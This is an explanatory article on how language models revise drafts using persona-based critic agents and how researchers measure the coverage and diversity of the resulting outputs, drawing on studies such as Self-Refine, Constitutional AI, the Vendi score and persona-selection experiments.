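# Revising language-model outputs with personas and critic agents, and the effect on coverage

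## How does a model revise its work with critics, and what does a persona add?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, which may include instructions, documents or an earlier conversation, and produces a response. Many applications use this response as it is. In others, a model comments on the response, and a model then rewrites it to address the comments. The same model can do all three tasks, because each call to it depends only on the text in the prompt.

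The critic is a model call that comments on a draft without rewriting it, and the reviser is a model call that rewrites the draft. A critique round is one pass of criticism followed by one revision. Developers often give the critic a persona, a role or viewpoint assigned in the prompt ("you are a theorist", "you are a hospital manager"), and often run several critics with different personas.

People use these loops to make a single report more complete, or to generate many outputs, such as two hundred research ideas, that should also differ from one another. Completeness and variety are easy to confuse, but revision could improve one while hurting the other.

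### The basic loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the loop as a short algorithm, and many later systems use variations of it. Let M be the model, x the task, yₜ the draft after t rounds and cₜ the comments on that draft. Each p stands for the instructions for one kind of call.

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_draft, x)
- Criticism: cₜ = M(p_critic, x, yₜ)
- Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_reviser, x, y₀, c₀, …, yₜ, cₜ)

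The critic gets only the task and the latest draft, while the reviser also gets every earlier draft and comment. Madaan and colleagues included that history so that the model would not repeat old mistakes. The loop ends when the comments contain a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or after a fixed number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four.

How well a model revises depends heavily on how specific the comments are. Madaan and colleagues asked for comments that pick out a phrase to change and propose a concrete fix. On a task of rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with such comments, 31.2 with generic ones, and zero with none. This is one reason to try a persona, which is a simple way to ask for less generic comments.

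The instructions around the persona matter at least as much. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) published their three prompts in full in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*. The drafting prompt contains a topic, some related papers, a list of existing ideas to avoid and a request for new ones. The critic sees the topic and the new ideas but not the papers, so it can't check the ideas against them. It must give one to five criticisms, all within five categories that include missing datasets and vague metrics. The reviser sees the topic, the ideas and the criticisms, and must return the same number of ideas, but it may replace any that are beyond repair. The critic isn't told to check whether ideas on the list are alike, so any effect on variety would be a side effect.

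### An example: heat in cities

Suppose a user prompts a model with "List five research questions about heat in cities", and the model's third question is "Do street trees keep people healthier in hot weather?" Three critics then receive the list. Their prompts differ only in the persona and in the one thing each critic is told to ask about.

| Critic | Prompt | Comment on the third item |
|---|---|---|
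| Theory | "You are a theorist. For each question, ask what mechanism would produce the answer." | "Trees can cool people by shading them or by evaporating water from their leaves. The question does not separate the two." |
| Applied | "You work for a city government. For each question, ask who could act on the answer." | "The parks department already plants trees. What it has to decide is where." |
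| Data | "You are a data analyst. For each question, ask whether anyone can measure the answer." | "Nobody records 'healthier'. Ambulance services do log the time and place of calls for heat illness." |

The reviser receives the list, the comments and the instruction "Rewrite the questions to deal with these comments. Keep five." The third item becomes: "On hot afternoons, do streets whose trees shade the pavement have fewer ambulance calls for heat illness than streets with as many trees that shade only roofs and gardens? A parks department could use the answer to choose planting sites."

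The revised question is better and more complete. A text's coverage is the share of relevant points on a fixed reference list that it contains. If the list is "mechanism, user, measure", the revision raised the question's coverage from none of the three points to all three. This test is biased, because the list repeats what the critics' prompts asked for. A fair list would have to come from another source, and it might include a point that none of the three critics had reason to raise, such as whether the trees would survive the next drought.

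Suppose twenty users run the same loop and get twenty lists. The coverage of the set is the share of reference points that appear in at least one list, and its diversity is how much the lists differ in content. If the data critic steers every question about health towards ambulance records, each list improves but the lists grow more alike. This fall in diversity is called homogenisation. The applied critic might instead increase diversity by sending one list towards bus stops and another towards school playgrounds. We cannot tell which of these happens by reading one revised item.

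### Origins, 2022 to 2024

An early version of the loop generated training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise its own answer against a written principle and rewrite it accordingly. The model did this four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from sixteen. They then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

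Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique first. Small models did better with the critique, but it made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the rewritten answer was an improvement. Some of the benefit of a critique round may therefore come from the second attempt, whatever the critic wrote. They also varied the number of principles. Using more principles did not raise the answers' harmlessness scores. They still expected it to make the answers more varied, which would have been useful for the next stage of training, but they did not measure this.

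Self-Refine followed in March 2023 and turned the loop into a general method for improving an answer without training. One of its tasks, writing a sentence that includes up to thirty given concepts, is a direct test of coverage. Averaged over three models, the score rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 49.7 after three rounds, with most of the gain in the first round. However, the critic only had to compare the sentence with the list of concepts in the prompt, and the heat example has no such list.

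*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described a related design in the same month. An "actor" attempts a task, an "evaluator" scores the attempt, and a third call writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three entries, and the actor starts again from scratch. This repeats until the evaluator passes the result. For some tasks, the evaluator ran tests on code or compared the answer with a known one. These checks provide evidence from outside the text, which a critic reading a list of research questions doesn't have.

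Personas came from a separate line of work. In CAMEL, a 2023 system, two model agents with fixed roles worked on a task together. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) instead let the model choose the roles. Its method, Solo Performance Prompting, takes place within a single response from one model. The model names several participants who suit the task, including a lead. The participants offer what they know, then the lead writes a draft, the others criticise it, and the lead revises until all of them are satisfied.

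Wang and colleagues tested Solo Performance Prompting on stories that had to include the answers to ten trivia questions. With a plain prompt, GPT-4's stories included 77.0 per cent of the answers, compared with 76.9 per cent after one round of Self-Refine and 84.7 per cent with Solo Performance Prompting. These figures again measure the coverage of a text, and they don't isolate the effect of criticism, because the personas had also contributed facts before the first draft. The weaker models they tried, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, did not show the benefit.

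*PersonaFlow* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses persona critics to help revise research questions. A researcher enters a question, and the model proposes three experts to comment on it. Each critic call receives the persona, the question and a list of papers, and returns exactly three critiques. In the paper's walkthrough, an imaginary researcher asks about using language models to promote healthy behaviour. She picks a "Behavior Psychology Researcher", who objects that the question lacks a theoretical framework and points to a model of how people change habits in stages. The system then offers three revised questions. The objection resembles that of the theory critic above, but here a person selects the expert, edits the expert's profile and chooses among the revisions. These choices add a source of variety that a fully automatic loop lacks.

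### Ways to arrange the critics

In the simplest arrangement one model criticises its own draft. Ueda and colleagues used this as their baseline.

A separate critic either reads different material from the writer or runs on a different model. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a writing assistant whose reviewer agent gets the current document and the writing goal but not the chat history. This keeps its review independent of any justifications the chat gives for weak paragraphs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) goes further by using a different model as the critic. A research agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol sends its five best candidate questions to GPT-6 Astra, but withholds its own scores and ranking so that they cannot influence the reply.

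A developer with several critics can run them in parallel or in sequence. In parallel, each critic receives the same draft and none receives another's comments. A merge step then combines the comments, and the reviser addresses them together. For the heat example, this takes five calls: one draft, three criticisms and one revision. In sequence, the reviser rewrites the list after each critic, which takes seven calls, and the data critic comments on questions already revised in response to the theory critic. The order of the critics then matters, because the final revision responds to the last critic. Constitutional AI used the sequential approach, with principles instead of personas.

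The merge step can simply paste the comments together, or it can filter them so that the reviser sees only some. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, built an elaborate filter for RoundtableReview, a system that reviews machine-written papers. Six personas, three academic and three from industry, each write up to three comments independently. Each persona then labels the others' comments, and has to disagree with at least three of them. The system drops any comment that three of the five other personas oppose. The persona that wrote a surviving comment can keep, revise or withdraw it, and the group votes, with some roles' votes counting more than others'. Finally, a "chair" merges duplicates and sends three to six recommendations to the agent that revises the paper.

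The filter receives up to eighteen comments per paper and keeps a little over four on average, whereas the two simpler reviewers that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison produced 13 to 18. When they removed the discussion, the average was still about four and a half, so the chair's limit seems to account for most of the reduction. Judges mostly preferred the revised papers to the first drafts, but their preferences measure quality rather than coverage. The filter may reduce coverage, because a problem that only one persona has spotted survives only if the weighted vote of the other five favours it.

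In open discussion, the loosest arrangement, the agents read and answer one another before anyone revises. The participants in Solo Performance Prompting work this way, as do the six reviewers in the middle stage of RoundtableReview. Discussion lets one critic correct another, but it also exposes each critic to the others' opinions, which is why Zhou and colleagues had critics write their first comments in isolation.

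### Where the persona goes

A persona is a piece of text that can go at the top of any prompt. Ueda and colleagues included one in all three of their prompts. The default was "You are an expert AI researcher", and the alternatives were experts in physics, chemistry, biology, finance or psychology who also know about AI. They tested the specialist persona on the critic alone, and then on the writer and reviser together, keeping the default for the other roles.

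A persona has a different effect on the writer, the critic and the reviser. In the heat example, a writer with the persona of a physicist might begin with the reflectivity of roofs and never list street trees. A physicist critic can only respond to a list that has already been written. A physicist reviser reads the same comments as any other reviser but may fix the problems differently. Giving the writer a persona is therefore the more direct way to get a varied set of ideas, while giving the critic one is meant to make the set more complete. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025) takes the first approach, giving different personas to the agents that generate ideas so that each contributes its own domain.

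A persona changes which comments a model is likely to make, but it adds no knowledge, because the theorist and the data analyst are the same model with the same parameters. Some systems also give each role its own sources or tasks. In RoundtableReview, the academic expert retrieves survey papers, the industry manager retrieves patents and the technical expert retrieves code repositories, so the personas work from different information. *Paper Circle* (2026), a system for analysing and reviewing papers, has seven roles, some of them defined more by a task than by a character. Its reproducibility checker, for example, looks for source code, settings, datasets and computing requirements. If such a system finds more problems than a single critic does, the documents or the checklist may be the reason, and the persona may have added little.

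### The hope and the worry

Loops of criticism and revision are common in research software in 2026. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI tools for every stage of research and describes such loops in idea generation, paper writing and simulated peer review. One system it covers, ARIS, works on a paper overnight and raised a draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision.

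Using several critics is meant to reproduce an advantage of human groups, in which a theorist, a city official and a data analyst each notice things the others miss. But one model playing all three roles may miss the same things each time. Kong and colleagues cite the study "Artificial Hivemind", which found that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions of the space of possible ideas. They suggest that this clustering may be a property of current models that adding more agents would not fix.

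In Fujimura's experiment, criticism substantially changed individual questions but never changed which question the agent chose. In each of five runs, the critic raised between 21 and 26 points about the candidate questions, and the agent adopted most of them. In a study of Swiss crops, for instance, the agent stopped using a computer-classified map as its reference data and used farmers' own declarations, because a method tuned and tested on the same map would share the map's errors. The agent's choice of question stayed the same partly because the instructions barred it from choosing or rejecting a question on the basis of a ranking or new topic from the critic.

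The runs overlapped a good deal, although no run had access to another. Four of the five chosen studies used the same kind of satellite data, and the first question in every run was about heat. Fujimura attributes the convergence partly to the model and partly to the procedure, which required a recent technology with public data. Every run had a critic, so the experiment cannot show whether criticism made the set more or less varied. But this critic had little chance to widen the set, because it came in after the agent had drawn up its list, and its new topics could not count in the choice.

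## How can coverage and diversity be measured?

Measuring coverage or diversity requires a rule for deciding when two passages make the same point. Researchers use several rules, and the choice can change the result.

### Coverage of a text

People who evaluate machine-written reports call each entry on a reference list a nugget, meaning one small piece of information that a good answer should contain. The term goes back to work by Voorhees in 2003, according to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). The coverage of a text is what Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, call nugget recall:

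coverage of a text = (points on the list that the text contains) ÷ (all points on the list)

A report that contains 5 of 12 points has a coverage of 42 per cent. Longer reports can cover more points, so Dietz and colleagues also calculate nugget density, the number of covered points per sentence. If a revision takes a report from 5 points in 10 sentences to 7 points in 28, its coverage rises from 42 to 58 per cent while its density falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

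Simple recall weights all points equally. Some evaluators instead label each point "vital" or "okay" and weight it accordingly. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a scheme with "must-have", "should-have" and "avoid" entries, where an "avoid" entry is wrong or off-topic information that counts against a report. Such entries are useful for judging revision because, under simple recall, a reviser that adds two good points and one error gains coverage and isn't penalized for the error.

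The format of the list also affects the count. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores each point as a question with a set of acceptable answers. If one source gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, a list of statements may contain two points, while a list of questions has one point with two acceptable answers.

### Who writes the list

People write the most careful lists. For NeuCLIR, a 2024 evaluation exercise, assessors read documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi and wrote 10 to 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 19 report requests, with no help from a language model. This takes a lot of work. It also has its own bias, because the assessors wrote their questions from a fixed collection of documents, and a report gets no credit for a good point they did not find there.

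Li and colleagues built a system that produces the list of questions automatically. A model summarises each document and writes questions and answers from the summary. The system then merges paraphrases, and a trained classifier picks the 20 best questions. Li and colleagues used these questions to rank 59 report-writing systems and compared the ranking with one based on a list written by people. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.73 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

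The figure fell to 0.32 when Li and colleagues used Llama instead of Claude to write the candidate questions. They mainly blame circularity. Ten of the 59 systems had used Llama to guess what a good report should answer and had then written their reports around those guesses, so their scores were highly inflated when Llama also wrote the reference list.

In the extreme case, Dietz and colleagues gave a report-writing system the human reference list itself, and it got near-perfect scores. Even without seeing the list, the system sometimes guessed an entry. For example, the system and the assessors wrote the same question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. The example about heat and street trees had a similar flaw, since its list repeated the critics' instructions.

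Lists also differ in difficulty. Of the automatic lists that Li and colleagues compared, one consistently produced higher scores than the human list and another consistently produced lower ones, so 60 per cent coverage on one list is not comparable with 60 per cent on another. Li and colleagues call list-making "inherently subjective", and scores on single topics varied widely between lists even when the overall rankings agreed. They cite an estimate that ten topics are enough to rank systems reliably, so comparing a single report before and after revision provides much weaker evidence.

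### Coverage of a set

For a set of texts, the formula counts each point once, however many texts contain it:

coverage of a set = (points on the list that at least one text contains) ÷ (all points on the list)

In this invented example, three reports about heat in cities go through a critique round, and an evaluator checks them against a list of 12 numbered points.

| | Points before revision | Points after revision |
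|---|---|---|
| Report A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Report B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Report C | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Coverage of each text | 5/12 = 42% | 7/12 = 58% |
| Coverage of the set | 10/12 = 83% | 8/12 = 67% |

The critics asked for points 3, 4 and 6 in all three reports. Every report improved, but making room for these points in Report C meant dropping points 9 and 10, which might be about outdoor workers and power cuts. No other report contained those two points, so the set as a whole got worse. Scoring each report separately misses this loss, and averaging the scores would show only the gain.

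The measure is most reliable when the list is complete, which is possible for some artificial problems. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, used puzzles for which a program can work out every valid answer. In one, a model learns what happens when someone disturbs parts of a small network, and it must propose a diagram of causes that fits. Many diagrams fit equally well. The model makes N proposals, and Chen, Lin and colleagues calculate three figures:

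- Validity = valid proposals ÷ N
- Uniqueness = proposals that do not repeat an earlier one ÷ N
- Recovery = distinct valid proposals ÷ number of valid answers that exist

Recovery is the coverage of a set of outputs that each make one point. It can be low even when every output is valid. Suppose the model's K most likely answers have a combined probability of α. In N independent outputs, the expected number of distinct valid answers is at most K + N(1 − α). If there are 100 valid answers and the 5 most likely have a combined probability of 95 per cent, 100 outputs will include at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 distinct valid answers on average. Expected recovery is then at most 10 per cent, even if validity is 100 per cent.

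Chen, Lin and colleagues found that in leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, validity often stayed high as the number of valid answers grew, while recovery fell. A critic that only looks for invalid answers would not help, because the problem was the fall in recovery.

### Diversity without a list

For an open-ended task, such as proposing research questions about heat in cities, nobody can list every good answer, so researchers usually compare the outputs with one another. Most start with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

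The simplest measure built on this is the non-duplicate ratio:

non-duplicate ratio = (outputs left after removing near-duplicates) ÷ (outputs generated)

Suppose two of five ideas have a similarity of 0.85 and every other pair is below 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes one of the two similar ideas and the ratio is 4/5, or 80 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, all five remain and the ratio is 100 per cent.

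Ueda and colleagues use this measure with a threshold of 0.8, taken from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Si and colleagues chose that threshold by looking through pairs of ideas by hand. They generated 4,000 ideas per topic, and only about 5 per cent passed the filter, although the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them.

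That 5 per cent cannot be compared with a ratio from Ueda and colleagues, who generated 100 ideas per topic for each design. The share of distinct ideas falls as a model generates more. A model that can produce only 200 distinct ideas could score 100 per cent on its first 100 outputs, but no more than 5 per cent on 4,000.

Mean pairwise cosine distance avoids the threshold. It averages the distance, 1 minus the similarity, over all pairs of the n outputs, where eᵢ is the vector for output i:

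mean distance = [2 ÷ n(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Three outputs with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so the mean is 0.4.

An average can't distinguish a set of evenly spread outputs from a set with a few tight clusters. The Vendi score can. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. The calculation starts from K, an n-by-n table of the similarities between all outputs, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. They behave like the shares of different species. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread:

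Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Four outputs that form two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs, give eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, about 0.69, and its exponential is 2, so the set is as diverse as two completely different outputs.

The mean pairwise distance of these four outputs is 0.67, because two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1. Four outputs that were each 0.67 apart would have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of about 3.5.

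The Vendi score also depends on how common each idea is. If 90 of 100 outputs contain one idea and 10 contain a completely different one, the score is about 1.4, although there are two ideas. Coverage would be the same even if only one output contained the rare idea. Coverage matters more to someone who plans to read every output and pick the best, while the Vendi score better describes what a typical handful of outputs will look like.

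In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared these measures with five experts' pairwise comparisons of diversity. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87 per cent of cases and mean pairwise distance in 81 per cent, so the two measures are closer in practice than the example suggests.

None of these measures accounts for quality. Four unrelated nonsense sentences would have a Vendi score close to 4, so Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the score with a quality measure. They also let the user define similarity, and the score can reflect only the differences that the similarity function detects.

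### Overlap between critics

Critique overlap applies the same kind of comparison to the critics' comments. If A and B are the sets of problems that two critics raise:

critique overlap = (problems in both A and B) ÷ (size of the smaller set)

Suppose a theory critic raises 4 problems, a data critic raises 10, and 3 are the same. Dividing the 3 shared problems by the theory critic's 4 gives an overlap of 75 per cent. The Jaccard index divides them by the 11 different problems raised in total, which gives 27 per cent. Both figures are correct, because the theory critic's findings were mostly redundant but the data critic also found 7 problems that the theory critic didn't.

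Dividing by the size of the smaller set lets a critic get a high overlap with everyone by raising every problem it can think of. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang and colleagues (2023) used this measure and several others to compare GPT-4's reviews with human reviews. Their main measure was the share of one reviewer's comments that another also made. For that measure, they repeated the comparison between human reviewers with the number of comments cut to match GPT-4's.

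The researchers also had to decide when two comments made the same point. GPT-4 extracted the criticisms from each review, paired those that matched and rated each match from 5 to 10. Its matching was too lenient, so they kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. Three of the researchers then checked 12,035 pairs of comments by hand. About 78 per cent of the matches were correct, and the procedure had found 88 per cent of the true ones. They also compared GPT-4's comments on one paper with human reviews of a different paper, to show how much overlap generic remarks would produce.

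Low overlap between the critics' comments shows that they raised different problems, but not that the reviser addressed those problems or that the final texts are more complete or varied.

### When do two ideas count as the same?

Every diversity measure depends on this question, and *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) directly tests three ways to answer it. The test uses hypotheses from a multi-agent system that explains unexpected findings in biology. Each hypothesis contains a causal chain that runs from a first molecular event through several steps to the finding. In an invented example, a drug blocks a transporter, bile acids build up in liver cells, the cells die, and a liver enzyme rises in the blood.

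Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced four edited versions of each such hypothesis. Two edits changed the wording but kept the mechanism, and two replaced one step of the chain. In the invented example, replacing the first step might make an immune reaction, instead of the drug, the cause of the bile acid build-up. A program compared each edited chain with the original and discarded any version that had changed too much or too little.

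Byun and colleagues then applied three rules to each pair of original and edited hypotheses. The word-overlap rule used TF-IDF, which gives shared rare words more weight than shared common ones, and treated a pair as the same if the similarity was at least 0.25. The embedding rule treated a pair as the same if the cosine similarity was at least 0.77. The third rule used an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which read both hypotheses and a rubric and answered "same" or "different". The table gives the share of pairs classified as different under each rule.

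| Edit | LLM judge | Embeddings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same chain | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New wording, and other names for the same steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First step replaced | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Middle step replaced | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Embeddings and word overlap failed on the first step because they produce one similarity score for the whole hypothesis. The swap leaves most of the words and content unchanged, so the score stays above the threshold. The difference would matter a great deal to a biologist because it changes what to test first, but it takes up only a small part of the text.

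The judge did better partly because its rubric defined hypotheses with different initiating events as different mechanisms. When Byun and colleagues removed the rubric and just asked whether the mechanisms were the same, the judge's rate fell from 83 to 38 per cent. The rate rose to 96 per cent when they kept the rubric and made the judge compare the initiating event, the route and the outcome separately before giving its verdict. The judge model and the hypotheses were the same each time.

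The low rate for middle steps is harder to interpret. Under the rubric, a different route counts as a different mechanism only if the difference matters to the explanation, so some of these pairs may really be "the same". The step-by-step version raised the rate from 13 to 21 per cent.

The three rules gave the same answer on 85 to 89 per cent of hypothesis pairs that hadn't been deliberately edited, so a researcher who checked only those pairs might conclude that the cheapest rule was good enough. Changing the thresholds didn't bring the rules into full agreement. Three judge models agreed on more than 96 per cent of pairs, but they all followed the same rubric, so this is evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

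The choice of measure can change a diversity score substantially. Ten hypotheses that differed only in their first step would probably count as one mechanism under word overlap and as nearly ten under the judge with the step-by-step rubric. The choice also affects measurements of revision, including Byun and colleagues' comparison of zero, one and five critique rounds, which uses the judge with the standard rubric. If a critic's feedback led the reviser to replace the first step of every hypothesis, an embedding measure could show almost no change.

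The audit covers only four confidential cases from one system, and no outside experts labelled the pairs. The exact percentages may not apply to research questions or essays, but the reason for the failure probably does, because any score for a whole text can miss a short but important change.

### Wording and length

The opposite error, mistaking different wording for different ideas, is also common. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes research on model-written stories whose wording differs but whose plots repeat. A measure based on vocabulary would rate such stories as diverse. Persona prompts could easily produce such texts, since a "theorist" and a "city official" may make the same request in different words.

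Text length also distorts diversity scores, and revision often makes texts longer. The Distinct score, an older measure of word variety, divides the number of different words or phrases by the total number. Common words recur as a text grows, so the score drops. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed this with artificial texts drawn from a single distribution of words, where longer texts scored much lower. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) found that all scores of this type correlate strongly with length, while scores that compare pairs of texts correlate only moderately.

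Extra length can also make texts look more distinct. Suppose two drafts share the idea "plant street trees", and revision adds a different city, dataset and budget to each. Their embeddings are likely to become less similar, and a duplicate filter that would have removed one draft may keep both revised versions. This is an increase in diversity if the reader wanted different plans for carrying out one idea, but not if the reader wanted different ideas. A fair test would compare texts of similar length, or reduce each text to its central idea before comparing.

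### How much diversity is right?

How much diversity is useful depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into eight types and defines what counts as a meaningful difference for each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variation in the answer isn't useful, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. Answers to a maths problem should differ in method but agree on the result, and riddles should differ in their creative elements.

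To test these definitions, they had 22 people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. LLM judges given the definition for the task had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human majority, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings and about 0.65 for vocabulary. Much of the judges' advantage came from questions with clear right answers. On creative writing, which is closer to generating research ideas, embeddings scored 0.79 and the three judges scored between 0.67 and 0.87, but this comparison used only 15 pairs. For open-ended work, this study gives no strong reason to prefer a judge to embeddings. The audit by Byun and colleagues gives a better reason to do so, at least where a small change in content matters.

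The wrong definition of diversity can lead models to give wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues used general prompts for "different" or "diverse" answers, models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. The definition also affects whether diversity seems to reduce quality. With diversity measured by vocabulary and quality by a general-purpose score, more diverse answers from GPT-4o were clearly worse. With measures designed for each task, the trade-off almost disappeared.

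Dhingra argues that one request can call for both agreement and variety. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the answers should agree on drug interactions and safe doses but offer a range of treatments. Similarly, twenty lists of research questions about heat in cities should suggest different studies but should not disagree about what ambulance services record.

Dhingra also separates variety across several answers from variety within one answer, and reports that current models tend to favour a single answer that combines many perspectives. Critique loops also push towards such answers, so the distinction matters when judging them. If revision gave all three reports in the invented example all 12 points, their content would become more alike and their diversity would fall. But the set's coverage would be 100 per cent, and no reader would miss a point. Homogenisation is harmful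 when the texts become both alike and incomplete, as they did in the table, and measuring the set's coverage is the only way to distinguish the two cases.

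## Does a persona change what a model says or only how it says it?

A persona changes the prompt and leaves the model itself alone. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. If x is the task, p is the persona and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is:

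P(y | p, x) = P(y₁ | p, x) × P(y₂ | p, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The persona is part of every factor, so it can affect both which idea the model picks and the words it uses, but it adds no knowledge. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call a persona "a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability".

In one paper's example, a birdwatcher asked for a new fitness product proposes a hiking app with routes that follow bird migration. Suppose a model proposes this app once in 1,000 answers to a plain prompt, but once in 5 when the prompt adds "You are a birdwatcher". The model can produce the idea without the persona, but someone who reads only 20 answers to the plain prompt will probably not see it.

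### One persona or many

Deng and colleagues found that personas of ordinary people, such as a "Zumba-loving college student", made GPT-4o's product ideas differ more between sessions but less within each session. The model proposed ten fitness products per session, one at a time, with its earlier ideas still in the conversation. Ideas within a session were more alike because the persona stays in the prompt and influences every idea.

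Deng and colleagues reduced this narrowing with a different instruction, which told the model to write short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and then expand them into full ideas. Personas and this instruction together produced more diverse ideas than human participants did. The researchers repeated the experiments with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, to check that the conclusions did not depend on GPT-4o.

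These results reflect content, because Deng and colleagues classified the ideas by meaning instead of comparing embeddings. Embeddings gave a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app, but gave two human suggestions to eat more fruit only 0.37.

A little arithmetic shows how the two effects combine. Suppose k personas each produce the same large number of outputs. Let W be the average distance between two outputs from the same persona, and B the average distance between outputs from different personas. Then:

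mean distance of the whole set = (1/k) × W + (1 − 1/k) × B

With one persona, only W counts, but with twenty, B makes up 95 per cent of the total. So if one user asks for a list of research questions about heat in cities, adding "You are a physicist" may narrow the list and lower its coverage. But if twenty users each add a different persona, their lists will probably be more diverse as a set.

### Choosing a set of personas

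Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested whether the choice of personas matters, using sets of five. They started with 997 short persona descriptions and computed an embedding for each. By the Vendi score, the descriptions amounted to only about 10 distinct personas.

They compared two aims. A space-filling set represents the whole pool, so most of the 997 personas have a close match among the five. A frontier set reaches for the edges, so the five are as different from one another as possible. For each aim, they either selected five personas from the pool or generated new personas first, which gives four methods:

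- *Coverage* selects five personas so that 90 per cent of the pool lies within the smallest possible distance of one of them.
- *Dispersion* selects the five whose closest pair is as far apart as possible.
- *MCMC*, named after a standard random-sampling technique, divides the embedding space into cells and generates new personas so that every cell the model can reach gets an equal share. Coverage then selects five.
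- *Evolution* picks out the most isolated personas, prompts a model to rewrite them, and keeps the rewrites that land in emptier regions. Dispersion then selects five.

| Set of five | Distance between the closest pair | Share of the pool close to one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 59% |
| Coverage | 10.5 | 90% |
| Dispersion | 21.0 | 0.5% |
| MCMC | 7.9 | 91% |
| Evolution | 24.4 | 0.2% |

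The frontier sets therefore represent almost none of the original personas, while the space-filling sets represent nearly all of them. However, the members of the space-filling sets are closer together than five personas picked at random.

Moon and colleagues tried the sets on three tasks, using the model Gemma 4 31B. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a tin can. Infinity-Chat is a collection of open-ended user requests, of which they used five. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. They used the same personas for all three tasks, without tuning them to any particular task.

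On alternative uses, the evolved personas raised response diversity by 78.8 per cent over a plain prompt:

| Prompt | Diversity | Categories per valid use | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.42 | 0.29 | 4.30 |
| Five random personas | 1.54 | 0.33 | 4.28 |
| Five evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.43 | 4.08 |

Random personas added less than 9 per cent, so most of the gain came from the choice of personas. The diversity column measures how large a region the responses' embeddings span, so a few outliers can inflate it. The category column is better evidence about content, because people sorted the uses into kinds. With the chosen personas, the category figure was 50 per cent higher than with the plain prompt and 30 per cent higher than with random personas.

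Random personas had a much larger measured effect on Infinity-Chat than on the noun task. On Infinity-Chat, the Vendi score of 50 responses was 1.39 with the plain prompt, 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with evolved ones. On the noun task, random personas left the score almost unchanged, at 89.15 compared with 89.13. That score measures how unrelated the ten nouns within one list are, so it doesn't capture differences between personas.

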